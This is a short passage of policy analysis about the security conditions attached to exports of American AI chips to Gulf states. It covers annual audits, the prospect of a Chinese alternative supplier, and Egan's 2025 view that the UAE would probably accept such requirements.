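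Even a real Chinese alternative would not justify dropping every security condition. The Gulf states have accepted restrictions in the past to get American chips, and a buyer may tolerate an annual audit much more readily than a refusal to sell. Egan thought in 2025 that the UAE might resist such requirements, but that accepting them was probably its most feasible option until another country could supply comparable chips.
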